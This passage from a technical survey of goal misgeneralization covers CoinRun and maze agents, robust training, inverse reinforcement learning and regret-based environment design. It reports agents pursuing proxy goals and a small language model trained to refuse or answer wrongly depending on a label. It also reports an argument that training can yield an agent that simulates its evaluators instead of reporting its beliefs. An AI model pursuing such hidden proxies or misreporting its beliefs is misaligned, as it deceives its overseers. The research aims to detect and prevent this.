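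Evidence from language models is thinner. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating arithmetic expressions. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values. When Gopher was then given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a generalization failure in a small model, Gemma 3 1B. They first trained it to respond in one of two styles with about equal probability. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. The questions are otherwise identical. They then used reinforcement learning on the A questions, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on the A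 questions and fell from 0.40 to 0 on the B questions.

The model hadn't lost the ability to answer, so this isn't a capability failure. But refusing to answer is a weak example of a goal, because a simple input-output rule describes it well. A variant is more convincing because the model gives the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, which requires knowing the correct one. As before, training on one label made performance on the other worse. Barzdukas and colleagues warn that natural failures may look quite different, so their result shows that reinforcement learning can select such behaviour once it exists, but not how often it arises by itself.

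### Is the goal only a description?

These agents may have no goals, and "it wants to reach the end" may just be a convenient way to describe a network that tends to move right. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measures of goal-directedness capture only how well a formal model fits a system. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders randomly counts as seeking cheese. Even when there is cheese, the mouse's behaviour may not show whether it wants that particular piece or any piece, or whether it wants to eat now or later.

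The agent-and-device test is open to this objection because it rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarizes Dennett's view as holding that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is a goal-directed agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent, and questions whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents in principle.

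Both definitions of goal misgeneralization are compatible with most of this. Shah and colleagues state that theirs does not require the agent to internally represent a goal or desire it, and Langosco and colleagues' depends only on what the agent appears to optimize. A description of what the agent appears to optimize can still be tested on a new level. If the agent is heading for the right-hand end, it will run past a coin, whereas if it has memorized a series of jumps, it will soon fall into a pit. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. For 89.73% of the pairs of objects, the scores correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often.

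The objection is stronger against attempts to name the exact goal. Langosco and colleagues note that the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right. They tested this with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and whenever it reached the wall, it kept moving right. This showed which of the two proxies the agent was following, but only because someone had thought of the second one and built a level to separate them. Finding one plausible proxy is enough to establish a failure, but not to predict what the agent will do in situations where untested candidates would lead to different behaviour.

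Looking inside the network is of limited help. Mini and colleagues found that eleven of the 128 channels at one stage of the maze network track the position of the cheese. By changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose, so something in this network does work like an internal goal. But those channels track the cheese, which is the intended goal, and the same network still failed to reach it in more than a quarter of the test mazes.

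## Does robustness to dynamics protect the goal?

If the maze network were better at getting round walls, it would presumably reach the corner faster on the occasions when it ignored the cheese. One might still hope that training an agent to cope with many different dynamics would improve its goal along with its skills. A short argument suggests otherwise:

1. A set of transition models scores every policy by one fixed reward function.
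2. Goal misgeneralization concerns which goal the agent's behaviour serves, not how well the agent copes with the transitions.
3. If two goals recommend the same behaviour under every transition model in the set, training on that set can't tell them apart.

So robust training can leave a proxy goal in place and make the agent better at pursuing it. Langosco and colleagues make much the same distinction, writing that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the dynamics and the reward. The argument is valid, but premise 3 is conditional, and much depends on how often its condition holds.

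### Why the scores can't separate the goals

Premise 3 has a short proof. Let 𝒫 be the set of transition models used in training, r the intended reward and r̃ the proxy. Suppose that the agent can tell which model it faces, and that under every P in 𝒫 any policy that is best for r̃ is also best for r. Let π̃ be a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly under every P. Then

$$V(\tilde{\pi}; P, r) \ \ge\ V(\pi; P, r) \qquad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every } P \in \mathcal{P}$$

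The inequality still holds if we average both sides over the models, with any weights, or take the minimum of each side over 𝒫. The regret of π̃ is zero under every P. Measured by the intended reward, the proxy-seeking policy therefore has the highest possible average return, the highest worst-case return and the lowest worst-case regret, so a policy with the right goal cannot score better on any of these criteria.

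Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise point out that non-distinguishing levels never provide a training signal against optimal pursuit of the proxy.

The proof doesn't show that the agent will learn the proxy. Varied dynamics might make the intended goal easier to learn, but nothing in the reward ensures this.

The assumption that the agent can tell which model it faces also matters. An agent that can't tell may have to compromise, and two rewards that agree on the best choice in each model can disagree on the best compromise. Suppose a robot must choose among three corridors. Either A or B is blocked, and both rewards value the open one at 1 and the blocked one at 0. C is always open, but the intended reward values it at 0.6 and the proxy at 0.1. If the robot knows whether A or B is blocked, both rewards favor the other one. If it doesn't know, maximin selects C under the intended reward and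 a coin toss between A and B under the proxy.

The robot that must choose between the coin and the end faces no such compromise if the coin is always at the end, because the same walk then achieves both goals, however slippery the floor. Suppose that the robot has learned to go to the end, and that training on slippery floors raises its chance of completing a walk from 0.8 to 0.95. If someone later moves the coin and leaves a hazard at the end that causes a loss of 1, the training raises the expected loss from 0.8 to 0.95. Langosco and colleagues worry about goal misgeneralization because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent only risks accidents.

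### Better planning towards the wrong reward

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) applies a similar argument to an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reward model scores the states along the predicted path. PlaNet, an agent built by other researchers, works roughly like this. It generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and refines its plan towards the sequences with the highest predicted reward.

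Improving the transition model would probably make such an agent less likely to act incompetently in new situations. But Ngo and colleagues argue that if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent would be "planning more competently towards the wrong goal".

Ngo and colleagues don't test the mechanism this argument proposes, and there doesn't seem to be a published experiment that tests it directly. Such an experiment would have to freeze a biased reward model, improve only the transition model, and measure how much of the intended reward the agent earns after a shift.

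The closest evidence is indirect. The agent that skilfully followed the wrong bot around the coloured spheres did worse than a random policy, so competence can make a wrong goal more harmful. Varied levels didn't prevent goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, and Langosco and colleagues concluded that "diversity of a different sort is needed". But the CoinRun agents had no separate transition model to improve, so their failure can't confirm the mechanism. The effect would also depend on the size of the bias. If the reward model is wrong only about rare situations, better predictions may do more good than harm.

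### What counts as dynamics?

Premise 1 is true by definition of a robust MDP, though it says only that the reward is fixed, not that it is wrong.

Premise 2 is easier to attack, because whether a change affects "the transitions" depends on how someone writes the problem down. Moving the coin could be any of the following:

- **A change of reward.** If the state records only where the robot is, the reward function must contain the coin's location. Moving the coin then changes the reward function.
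- **A change of initial state.** If the state also records where the coin is, "1 for touching the coin" covers every level, and a moved coin is just a different starting point.
- **A change of dynamics.** If every run starts with a step in which the environment places the coin at random, then moving the coin changes the transition probabilities of that step.

Researchers describe the relation between the initial state and the dynamics in different ways. For Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a level fixes both the initial-state distribution and the transitions. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include the initial-state distribution in what they call the dynamics. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, treat moved objects, changed initial conditions and changed transition functions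 all as interventions on the process that generates the agent's data.

This objection refutes the claim that robustness to "dynamics" can never affect the goal. If the uncertainty set includes different placements of the coin, then "reach the coin" and "reach the end" no longer call for the same behaviour throughout the set, and the condition in premise 3 fails. But a set that covers only friction, jump height and the speed of enemies still meets that condition. Both kinds of set can be described as uncertainty about "dynamics", so one has to check what varies.

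### Different dynamics can reveal a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches an expert act and tries to infer the expert's reward function, has a well-developed theory of when varied dynamics separate candidate goals. Watching the expert in one environment is usually not enough to identify the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons. The first is representational unidentifiability, which means that the observer can never learn the reward's units or zero point, though these make no difference to behaviour. The second and more serious is experimental unidentifiability, in which two rewards both explain what the expert did in the observed environment but would lead to different behaviour in others.

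In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through y only when that adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one maze, the agent goes to y because x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows that y is rewarding and roughly how its reward compares with that of x.

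If the observer can choose any transitions at all, a simple procedure recovers the whole reward function. The observer first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. For every other state s, the agent then chooses between staying in s and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Accepting the gamble reveals that

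$$\alpha R_{\min} + (1-\alpha) R_{\max} \ \ge\ R(s)$$

and refusing it reveals the opposite. Each answer halves the range in which R(s) can lie. Because one environment can test all the states at once, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. Making the estimate a hundred times more precise takes about seven more environments.

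Observers can rarely change an environment's dynamics freely, so Amin and Singh also tested an observer who could only add walls. On a 10-by-10 grid, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best reward estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes chosen to be informative, the largest error averaged 0.27. With randomly drawn mazes, the better of two methods reduced that average to 0.97 and then seemed to stop improving.

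Later work made the conditions exact. It usually assumes an expert who favours better actions but keeps some randomness, so that its policy π gives every action a positive probability. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a formula for every reward that could explain such a policy:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

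Here T is the transition function and λ sets how much the expert randomizes. The function v is arbitrary, so one environment leaves one free number for every state. A second environment gives a second formula with its own v but the same r. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two suitably different environments determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues make "suitably different" precise with a necessary and sufficient condition on the rank of a matrix built from the two sets of transitions.

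They also show that unless the two observed environments differ enough to meet a related condition, some reward explains the experts in both perfectly but leads to a suboptimal policy in a third. This is very close to goal misgeneralization, because a wrong goal fits all the available dynamics and fails under new ones.

Observing experts in more environments can't remove every ambiguity about the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be identified if the state includes a variable that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather. This is often harmless, but only while the agent can't control the variable. In their windy grid world, a reward learned from four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, was still good enough to train an optimal policy for a new distribution. But a robot that values warm days behaves just like one that doesn't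 until it can control the temperature.

Environments that differ only slightly can also mislead an observer who has limited data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case with two states in which the true reward is 1 for being in the second. In one environment the actions have no effect, and in another they have almost none. The exact negation of the true reward explains the expert perfectly in the first and almost perfectly in the other. In a third environment, where actions do matter, it performs poorly. The first two environments satisfy the rank condition, so an observer with perfect knowledge of the experts' policies could have ruled the negated reward out. For two environments, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the error in any new one by a multiple of

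$$\frac{\hat{\varepsilon}}{\sin^{2}(\theta/2)}$$

where ε̂ measures how imperfectly the inferred reward explains the experts and θ is an angle that measures how differently the two sets of transitions constrain the reward. As θ shrinks, even a tiny imperfection permits a large error.

Villin and colleagues split the bound more usefully. One part of the error shrinks as the observer collects more demonstrations. The other comes from features of the reward that matter in the new environment but cannot be learned under any of the available dynamics, so more data from those dynamics will not reduce it. In their tests on randomly generated problems, an observer saw 100 demonstrations and then faced 1,000 new sets of dynamics. The worst shortfall was 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, and 0.03 when the observer cycled through ten environments that were all quite different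 from each other. When the ten environments differed unevenly, cycling lowered the shortfall only from 0.24 to 0.20, while choosing the most informative environments lowered it to 0.13. When all ten gave the same information about the reward, it made no difference which of them the observer used.

These results seriously weaken the argument if premise 3 is meant to describe the usual case. But they concern an observer and an expert who already has the right goal, and an agent in training is neither. Villin and colleagues' method often selected mazes in which every goal was walled off, because an expert who wanders evenly shows the observer that no reachable square is worth more than another. An agent trained by reward would learn nothing from such a maze.

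The theory applies most directly to checking an agent after training. Designers can treat the trained agent as the expert, put it in varied environments and infer what it appears to be pursuing. This would expose a proxy goal but wouldn't replace it. The lesson applies to training by analogy, with the reward signal taking the place of the demonstrations. Moving the coin in 2% of the CoinRun levels worked because the two goals led to different rewards in those levels.

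### Low regret requires knowing what affects the reward

A more ambitious objection to premise 2 is that competence and goals stop being separate once an agent is robust enough. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough family of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility (their term for reward). The family consists of changes that set a single variable to a fixed value or remap its values, and random mixtures of these changes. The agent is told which shift has occurred. When regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

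The proof infers probabilities from the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on which of two doors hides a coin, and the coin is behind the left door with an unknown probability p. The agent is then told that, with probability q, somebody has moved the coin to the left door. The chance that it is there becomes q + (1 − q)p, and an optimal agent switches its bet to the left door when this passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. With enough mixtures of this kind, Richens and Everitt can recover the probabilities and the causal structure from the agent's choices alone.

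An agent that always runs to the end of a CoinRun level has high regret once the coin moves, so it doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition. An agent that satisfied it would have to take account of where the coin is. In this sense, broad enough robustness on the true reward includes knowing what that reward depends on.

But the theorem assumes low regret under all those shifts, including the ones that separate the coin from the end, and doesn't show how to achieve it by training on fewer. It also assumes the utility is known and fixed, and excludes shifts that change it. That utility need not be the intended one. By the same reasoning, an agent that pursues "reach the end" with low regret under every shift must know about pits, enemies and walls, but it needn't know about a coin that has no effect on reaching the end.

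Even full knowledge of the dynamics wouldn't determine an agent's goal. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is enough to find good policies for any objective defined over the same variables, which they present as a possible explanation of general competence. It also means that a model of where coins are is as useful for avoiding them as for collecting them.

The original theorem also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, like the bet on the doors, which excludes Markov decision processes. Richens and Everitt expected it to extend further, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequential problems in which actions change the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) adds that generalizing across environments takes strictly more knowledge of the environment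 than generalizing across tasks. Both follow-ups concern what a capable agent must know, so they don't determine which goal it uses that knowledge for.

### Which variations help

The example of the coin and the end illustrates the part of the original argument that still holds. The table gives the training scores of two robots, one that always walks to the end and one that always walks to the coin, on floors where a walk succeeds with probability 0.8 to 0.95.

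| What varies in training | What earns the reward | Robot that walks to the end | Robot that walks to the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the floor, with the coin at the end | Reaching the coin | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| The floor and the coin's position | Reaching the coin | 0 | 0.8 to 0.95 |
| The floor and the coin's position | Reaching the end, by mistake | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0 |

A designer who has only seen coins at the end of levels might well make the mistake in the last row and write a reward that checks for reaching the end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward stays reliable in levels where the candidate goals differ, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these levels. Designers can therefore count on varied dynamics to improve an agent's goal only where the variation makes the candidate goals lead to different behaviour and the correct reward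 scores that behaviour.

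## Training on the worst levels: lowest return against highest regret

Designers who suspect that a robot has learned "reach the end" can train it on levels with the coin elsewhere. If nobody has thought of the proxy, the training method has to find the levels that expose it. It can do this with an adversary, a program that picks levels on which the robot does badly. "Badly" can mean a low return or a high regret, and the choice matters a lot. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary training on random levels, first in proofs and then in three small games.

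### How a proxy survives ordinary training

In the basic version of their model, the policy can see which level θ it is in, and the reward function is the same everywhere. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy r̃ is also best for the intended reward r. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy π̃ that is best for the proxy loses more than C on the intended reward:

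$$V(\tilde{\pi}; \theta, r) \;<\; \max_{\pi} V(\pi; \theta, r) - C$$

The definition requires only one such policy because the proxy doesn't always determine what to do. If walls block the way to the end, all policies are equally bad at reaching it, so a robot whose only goal is to reach the end might or might not pick up the coin.

Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels. The dangerous case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

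Training rarely finds the best policy, so in this model it is guaranteed only to find one whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. By the first theorem, if returns are scaled from 0 to 1 and α ≤ ε, one of the policies within this tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best intended return there by more than βC.

The proof considers a policy that follows the proxy on every level. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, the share of training levels that are distinguishing. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels and 90% of later ones, and that a robot loses more than 0.8 when it misses the coin. A designer who trains to within 0.02 of the best average may get a robot that loses at most 0.01 in training and more than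 0.72 afterwards.

Like the lemma that Friedl and colleagues proved, this theorem shows only that the failure is possible, not how likely it is.

### Low regret on every level

The second theorem replaces average return with minimax regret over levels. Because the policy can see the level, a single policy can be the best one in every level at once, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture Λ of levels:

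$$V(\pi; \Lambda, r) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \Lambda, r) - \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every } \Lambda$$

The robot that ignores the coin has a regret above 0.8 wherever the coin has moved, so a tolerance of 0.02 excludes it, however rare those levels are in training. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best return on every mixture is an approximate minimax-regret policy. If the adversary finds only a mixture whose regret is within η of the worst, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

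The two theorems use the same symbol for their tolerances, but the second tolerance is much harder to achieve. A policy can be within 0.02 of the best average return and still fail totally on 2% of levels, whereas being within 0.02 of the smallest worst-case regret rules out total failure on any level. So the second theorem comes close to assuming what it proves, and most of the difficulty lies in whether a real training method can find the worst levels and learn from them.

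### Why the lowest return is a poor guide

A robot that ignores a moved coin earns nothing, so an adversary that minimizes return might also expose it. But the adversary can instead wall off the goal, as Dennis and colleagues found. Suppose there are just two levels. In the first, walls surround the coin. In the second, the coin is reachable but off the route to the end.

| Policy | Return, coin walled in | Return, coin reachable | Lowest return | Highest regret |
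|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always walks to the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Walks to the coin when it can | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both policies have a lowest return of 0, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the second. Minimax regret favors the second because both policies have zero regret when the coin is walled in, and the second has lower regret when the coin is reachable.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. If the best possible return on the hardest level is 0.3, a policy can satisfy maximin while earning only 0.3 on levels where it could have earned 1, provided that some policy earns exactly 0.3 on those levels. In the extreme case, where a level is unsolvable, every policy satisfies maximin.

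Deleting the unsolvable levels would help in principle in these mazes. The discount factor is 0.999 and no shortest path exceeds 128 steps, so every solvable maze with a single piece of cheese allows a return of at least 0.88, and a maximin policy would have to earn nearly that much in all of them. But solvability is easy to check in a small maze and may be very hard to check elsewhere, and some solvable levels may allow much lower returns than others.

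### From the theorems to training methods

Domain randomization, the usual way to train on many levels, draws each batch at random from a fixed distribution and maximizes the average return. Unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead adapts the distribution to the agent during training. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomization as the special case of unsupervised environment design in which the program that picks the levels assigns them all equal value.

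Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a level generator alongside two agents. The generator's reward is the second agent's return minus the first's, which serves as an estimate of regret.

Most later methods do without the second agent. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. Prioritized level replay (PLR) generates random levels, scores the agent on each, and keeps the high-scoring levels in a buffer for further training. Its "robust" version updates the agent only on levels from the buffer. ACCEL also randomly edits high-scoring levels, so one useful level can produce many similar ones.

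### Cheese, dishes and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested domain randomization, robust PLR and ACCEL in grid-world versions of games from Langosco and colleagues' experiments. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents at 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested each agent separately on levels meant to be distinguishing and on ordinary levels.

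| Game | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share below which domain randomization failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The agents failed by pursuing the wrong goal. Below these thresholds, they still did well on ordinary levels, and in the cheese games they reliably reached the corner or the dish when the cheese was somewhere else.

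The regret-based methods usually did better. In the corner game, all of them learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some needed fewer. ACCEL did best when it had exact regrets, generalizing correctly in every game at every share above zero. The published settings imply that a run of a cheese game generates roughly 1.5 million levels, so at the smallest share, one in 100,000, about fifteen would be distinguishing. ACCEL could generalize correctly from so few because it filled its buffer with edited copies of them.

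When there were no distinguishing levels to copy, the edits in the main experiments could not create any, because they never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys. A variant whose edits could make these changes avoided goal misgeneralization even without distinguishing levels to copy.

Training longer with domain randomization only partly substituted for regret-based training. In the dish game, domain randomization with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued past 200 million steps. With fewer distinguishing levels, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. However, regret-based runs took about twice as long per training step because the adversary also has to evaluate levels.

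These thresholds shouldn't be applied to other systems. In the dish game, the agent's input showed the dish in six channels and the cheese in only one, which made the dish easier to learn. With one channel for each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Brown and Young also found that some features attract agents more than others, with a cross shape the most influential and the colour black the least. The first theorem's condition, that α is no larger than ε, doesn't include any of these factors.

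The maximin adversaries failed more completely than the theorem requires, because their agents did badly even on ordinary levels. In the corner game, about 80% of the levels in the adversary's buffer were unsolvable under most training distributions, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The proposed explanation is that an agent that never receives any reward has nothing to learn from, whether its levels are impossible or only too hard.

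### Estimating regret without knowing the best return

For the cheese games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed the best possible return from the shortest path. For keys and chests, they had a program check 21,600 possible collection orders in every level. Nobody can compute the best possible return for most real tasks, so they also tested a sample-based estimate of regret, which is the highest return the agent has ever earned on a level minus its current average.

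In keys and chests, this estimate made ACCEL worse than domain randomization. When chests are rare, an agent seldom opens many of them by chance. The highest recorded return is then too low, so the level seems to offer little room for improvement and the adversary favours other levels. ACCEL also did worse than PLR, apparently because editing levels let it optimize the mistaken estimates further.

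The problem extends beyond this game. Rutherford and colleagues compared two popular estimates of regret with an agent's success rate on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task. One correlated weakly with success rate, and the other was too noisy to separate levels the agent had mastered from levels it could still learn from. Exact regret worked well where they could compute it. They proposed scoring a level by its "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. The score is highest for levels the agent solves half the time. *Dreaming in Code* also uses this score.

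Learnability suits an agent that lacks skill, but it could be a bad score for an agent with the wrong goal. If a robot always runs past a moved coin, p is 0, so the level's learnability is also 0, even though its regret is as high as it can be. The sampled estimate of regret is 0 too, because the highest return on record is 0. PAIRED has a similar weakness if its second agent has learned the same proxy, since neither agent beats the other. All three scores depend on some agent reaching the coin at least occasionally, perhaps by accident, and a very capable proxy-seeker may rarely do so. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

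Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, offer a better estimate, though not a complete answer. If an agent wanders into a situation from which it expects more than it expected at the start, then a better policy must have been available. With deterministic transitions and accurate expectations V, this gives a lower bound:

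$$\text{regret} \;\ge\; \max_{n}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{k} r_k + \gamma^{n} V(s_n)\right] - V(s_0)$$

They tested a version of this in mazes with a key and a locked door. Only a small fraction of random mazes require the key, so the useful levels are rare, as distinguishing levels are. PLR did extremely poorly with the older estimates and much better with the new one. A generator that builds each maze while the agent explores it did better still, but took about four times as long to train. These experiments tested skill, not goals. Also, because learned expectations can make an impossible level look promising, the new estimate gives zero to any level the agent has never solved. That would again include levels on which a proxy-seeker always misses the coin.

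### Regret that no policy can remove

The second theorem also assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. If it can't, even the best policy may have some regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two levels that look identical to the agent. Each is a corridor ending in a T-junction, with the goal to the left in one level and to the right in the other. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn earns −1, so an agent that guesses averages 0, while a policy made for either level alone would earn 1. The regret is therefore 1 in both levels, and more training will not reduce it.

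Suppose the agent could also train in ordinary mazes worth 0.9. Its regret there can't exceed 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing T-junctions and the agent never learns to solve mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Any behaviour in the mazes is compatible with minimax regret, because the T-junction is always the worst case.

This makes goal misgeneralization possible again. If ignoring the coin gives a regret of 0.9 and some unrelated level has an unavoidable regret of 1, a coin-ignoring policy can still be a minimax-regret policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to hidden levels by adding a term to the permitted shortfall. The term is the unavoidable regret of the worst mixture of levels minus that of the deployment mixture, and in this example it would be large enough to allow the coin-ignoring policy.

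Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in rounds. The first round finds a minimax-regret policy. The second keeps the agent's behaviour unchanged in every sequence of events that could occur in the levels the adversary chose, removes those levels, and minimizes the worst regret over the rest. Further rounds repeat this until no levels remain. Beukman and colleagues prove that this procedure never raises the overall worst-case regret, and that no round raises the worst regret on the remaining levels.

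In one test, an agent must pull the correct one of 64 levers. Some levels reveal the answer, and others hide it but multiply the reward by ten. PLR with exact regrets trained the agent almost entirely on levels that hide the answer, where it can do no better than guess, and the agent then failed on levels that reveal it. An agent trained with the refined method guessed equally well and chose correctly whenever it could see the answer.

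Beukman and colleagues built these tests to have unavoidable regret, which they acknowledge had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. Their method also requires checking whether a given sequence of events could have come from an earlier level, which is easy to compute in a lever game but may not be in other environments. Neither group tested the refinement on an agent with a proxy goal.

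When training can't remove all regret, it matters which losses remain. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that regret, the shortfall from the optimum, doesn't distinguish a missed benefit from a disaster. A robot that fails to collect a coin worth 0.9 has the same regret as one that destroys something worth 0.9. They suggest comparing the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent, and judging a loss by how far it lowers value from that baseline towards the value of a world arranged without regard to human preferences. A minimax-regret adversary doesn't make this comparison, so it may concentrate on levels where the agent only misses coins.

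### Reachable levels and reliable rewards

An adversary can choose only among levels that somebody can build or generate. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several ways to construct environments for training reasoning models, including adversarial design, generated code, learned world models and live applications. These methods make the available levels more likely to include distinguishing ones, but the theorem covers only mixtures of the available levels.

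In practice, the levels available for training don't have to include every level the agent meets later. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the distinguishing training levels to those with cheese in a square region around the corner, some regret-based agents still learned to find cheese anywhere, while domain randomization failed for every size of region. If none of the available levels is distinguishing, regret-based training can't help, and they suggest other remedies, such as asking an expert.

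The reward also has to be right on the levels the adversary finds. If it mistakenly rewards reaching the end, a robot that correctly walks to a moved coin has a regret of 1, so the adversary will supply such levels until the robot learns to ignore coins. Domain randomization might produce too few of these levels to teach the robot this. Regret-based training makes reward mistakes matter more in the rare levels that designers are least likely to have checked.

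Sometimes no correct reward is available. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. If nobody recorded whether the sun was shining, the reward for an answer about sunshine can depend only on what the developers observed. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training strategy is indifferent between agents that act optimally under every shift, it may produce an agent that simulates its evaluators instead of reporting its beliefs. Minimax regret is indifferent in this way because all such agents have zero regret on the training reward. An adversary could therefore choose any weather without penalizing the simulator.

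Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels and encourage safe behaviour there. Training would then need a range of possible rewards for those levels, whereas their experiments used a single reward function throughout.

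## Inferring a range of possible rewards and planning cautiously

A planner can hedge between rewards only if it has more than one candidate. The robot that called a person had two, because its designers had listed "end" and "coin". Designers more often supply a single reward function, some demonstrations or labelled examples. Conservative reward inference treats whatever they supply as evidence about the intended goal. It keeps every reward function that fits this evidence and avoids actions on which those functions disagree.

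### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to a reward function that a designer wrote by hand, called a proxy reward. It assumes that the designer chose the proxy because it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, where the designer expected to use it. This assumption doesn't imply anything about how well the proxy works elsewhere. If two reward functions produce the same behaviour in the training environment, either could be the one the designer had in mind, even though the designer wrote down only one.

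They make this precise for rewards that are weighted sums. A trajectory ξ has features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on grass, and its reward is wᵀφ(ξ), where w holds the weight of each feature. Let M̃ be the training environment and w̃ the weights that the designer wrote. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's trajectories when it plans with w̃ in M̃. By assumption, a designer who really wants w writes w̃ with a probability proportional to exp(βwᵀφ̃), where β sets how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each w after seeing w̃:

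$$\Pr(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}\right)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\ \Pr(w)$$

Pr(w) is the prior, and Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Computing each term requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum. One approximation uses a random sample of proxies. Another treats the proxy as β demonstrations of good behaviour in the training environment and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them.

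Suppose a designer wants one of three rewards, "end", "coin" or "start", and writes down one of the three, possibly not the one they want. The "start" reward gives 1 for staying put. In training the coin is always at the end, so a robot that plans with "end" or "coin" earns both of those rewards, and one that plans with "start" earns neither. If β is 3, a designer who wants "end" writes "end" with probability e³/(2e³ + 1), or 0.49. A designer who wants "coin" is equally likely to write "end", because it works just as well in training. A designer who wants "start" writes "end" with probability 1/(2 + e³), or 0.05. If the three rewards were equally likely beforehand, then once the robot reads "end", the probability that the designer wants "end" is 48%, "coin" 48% and "start" 4%.

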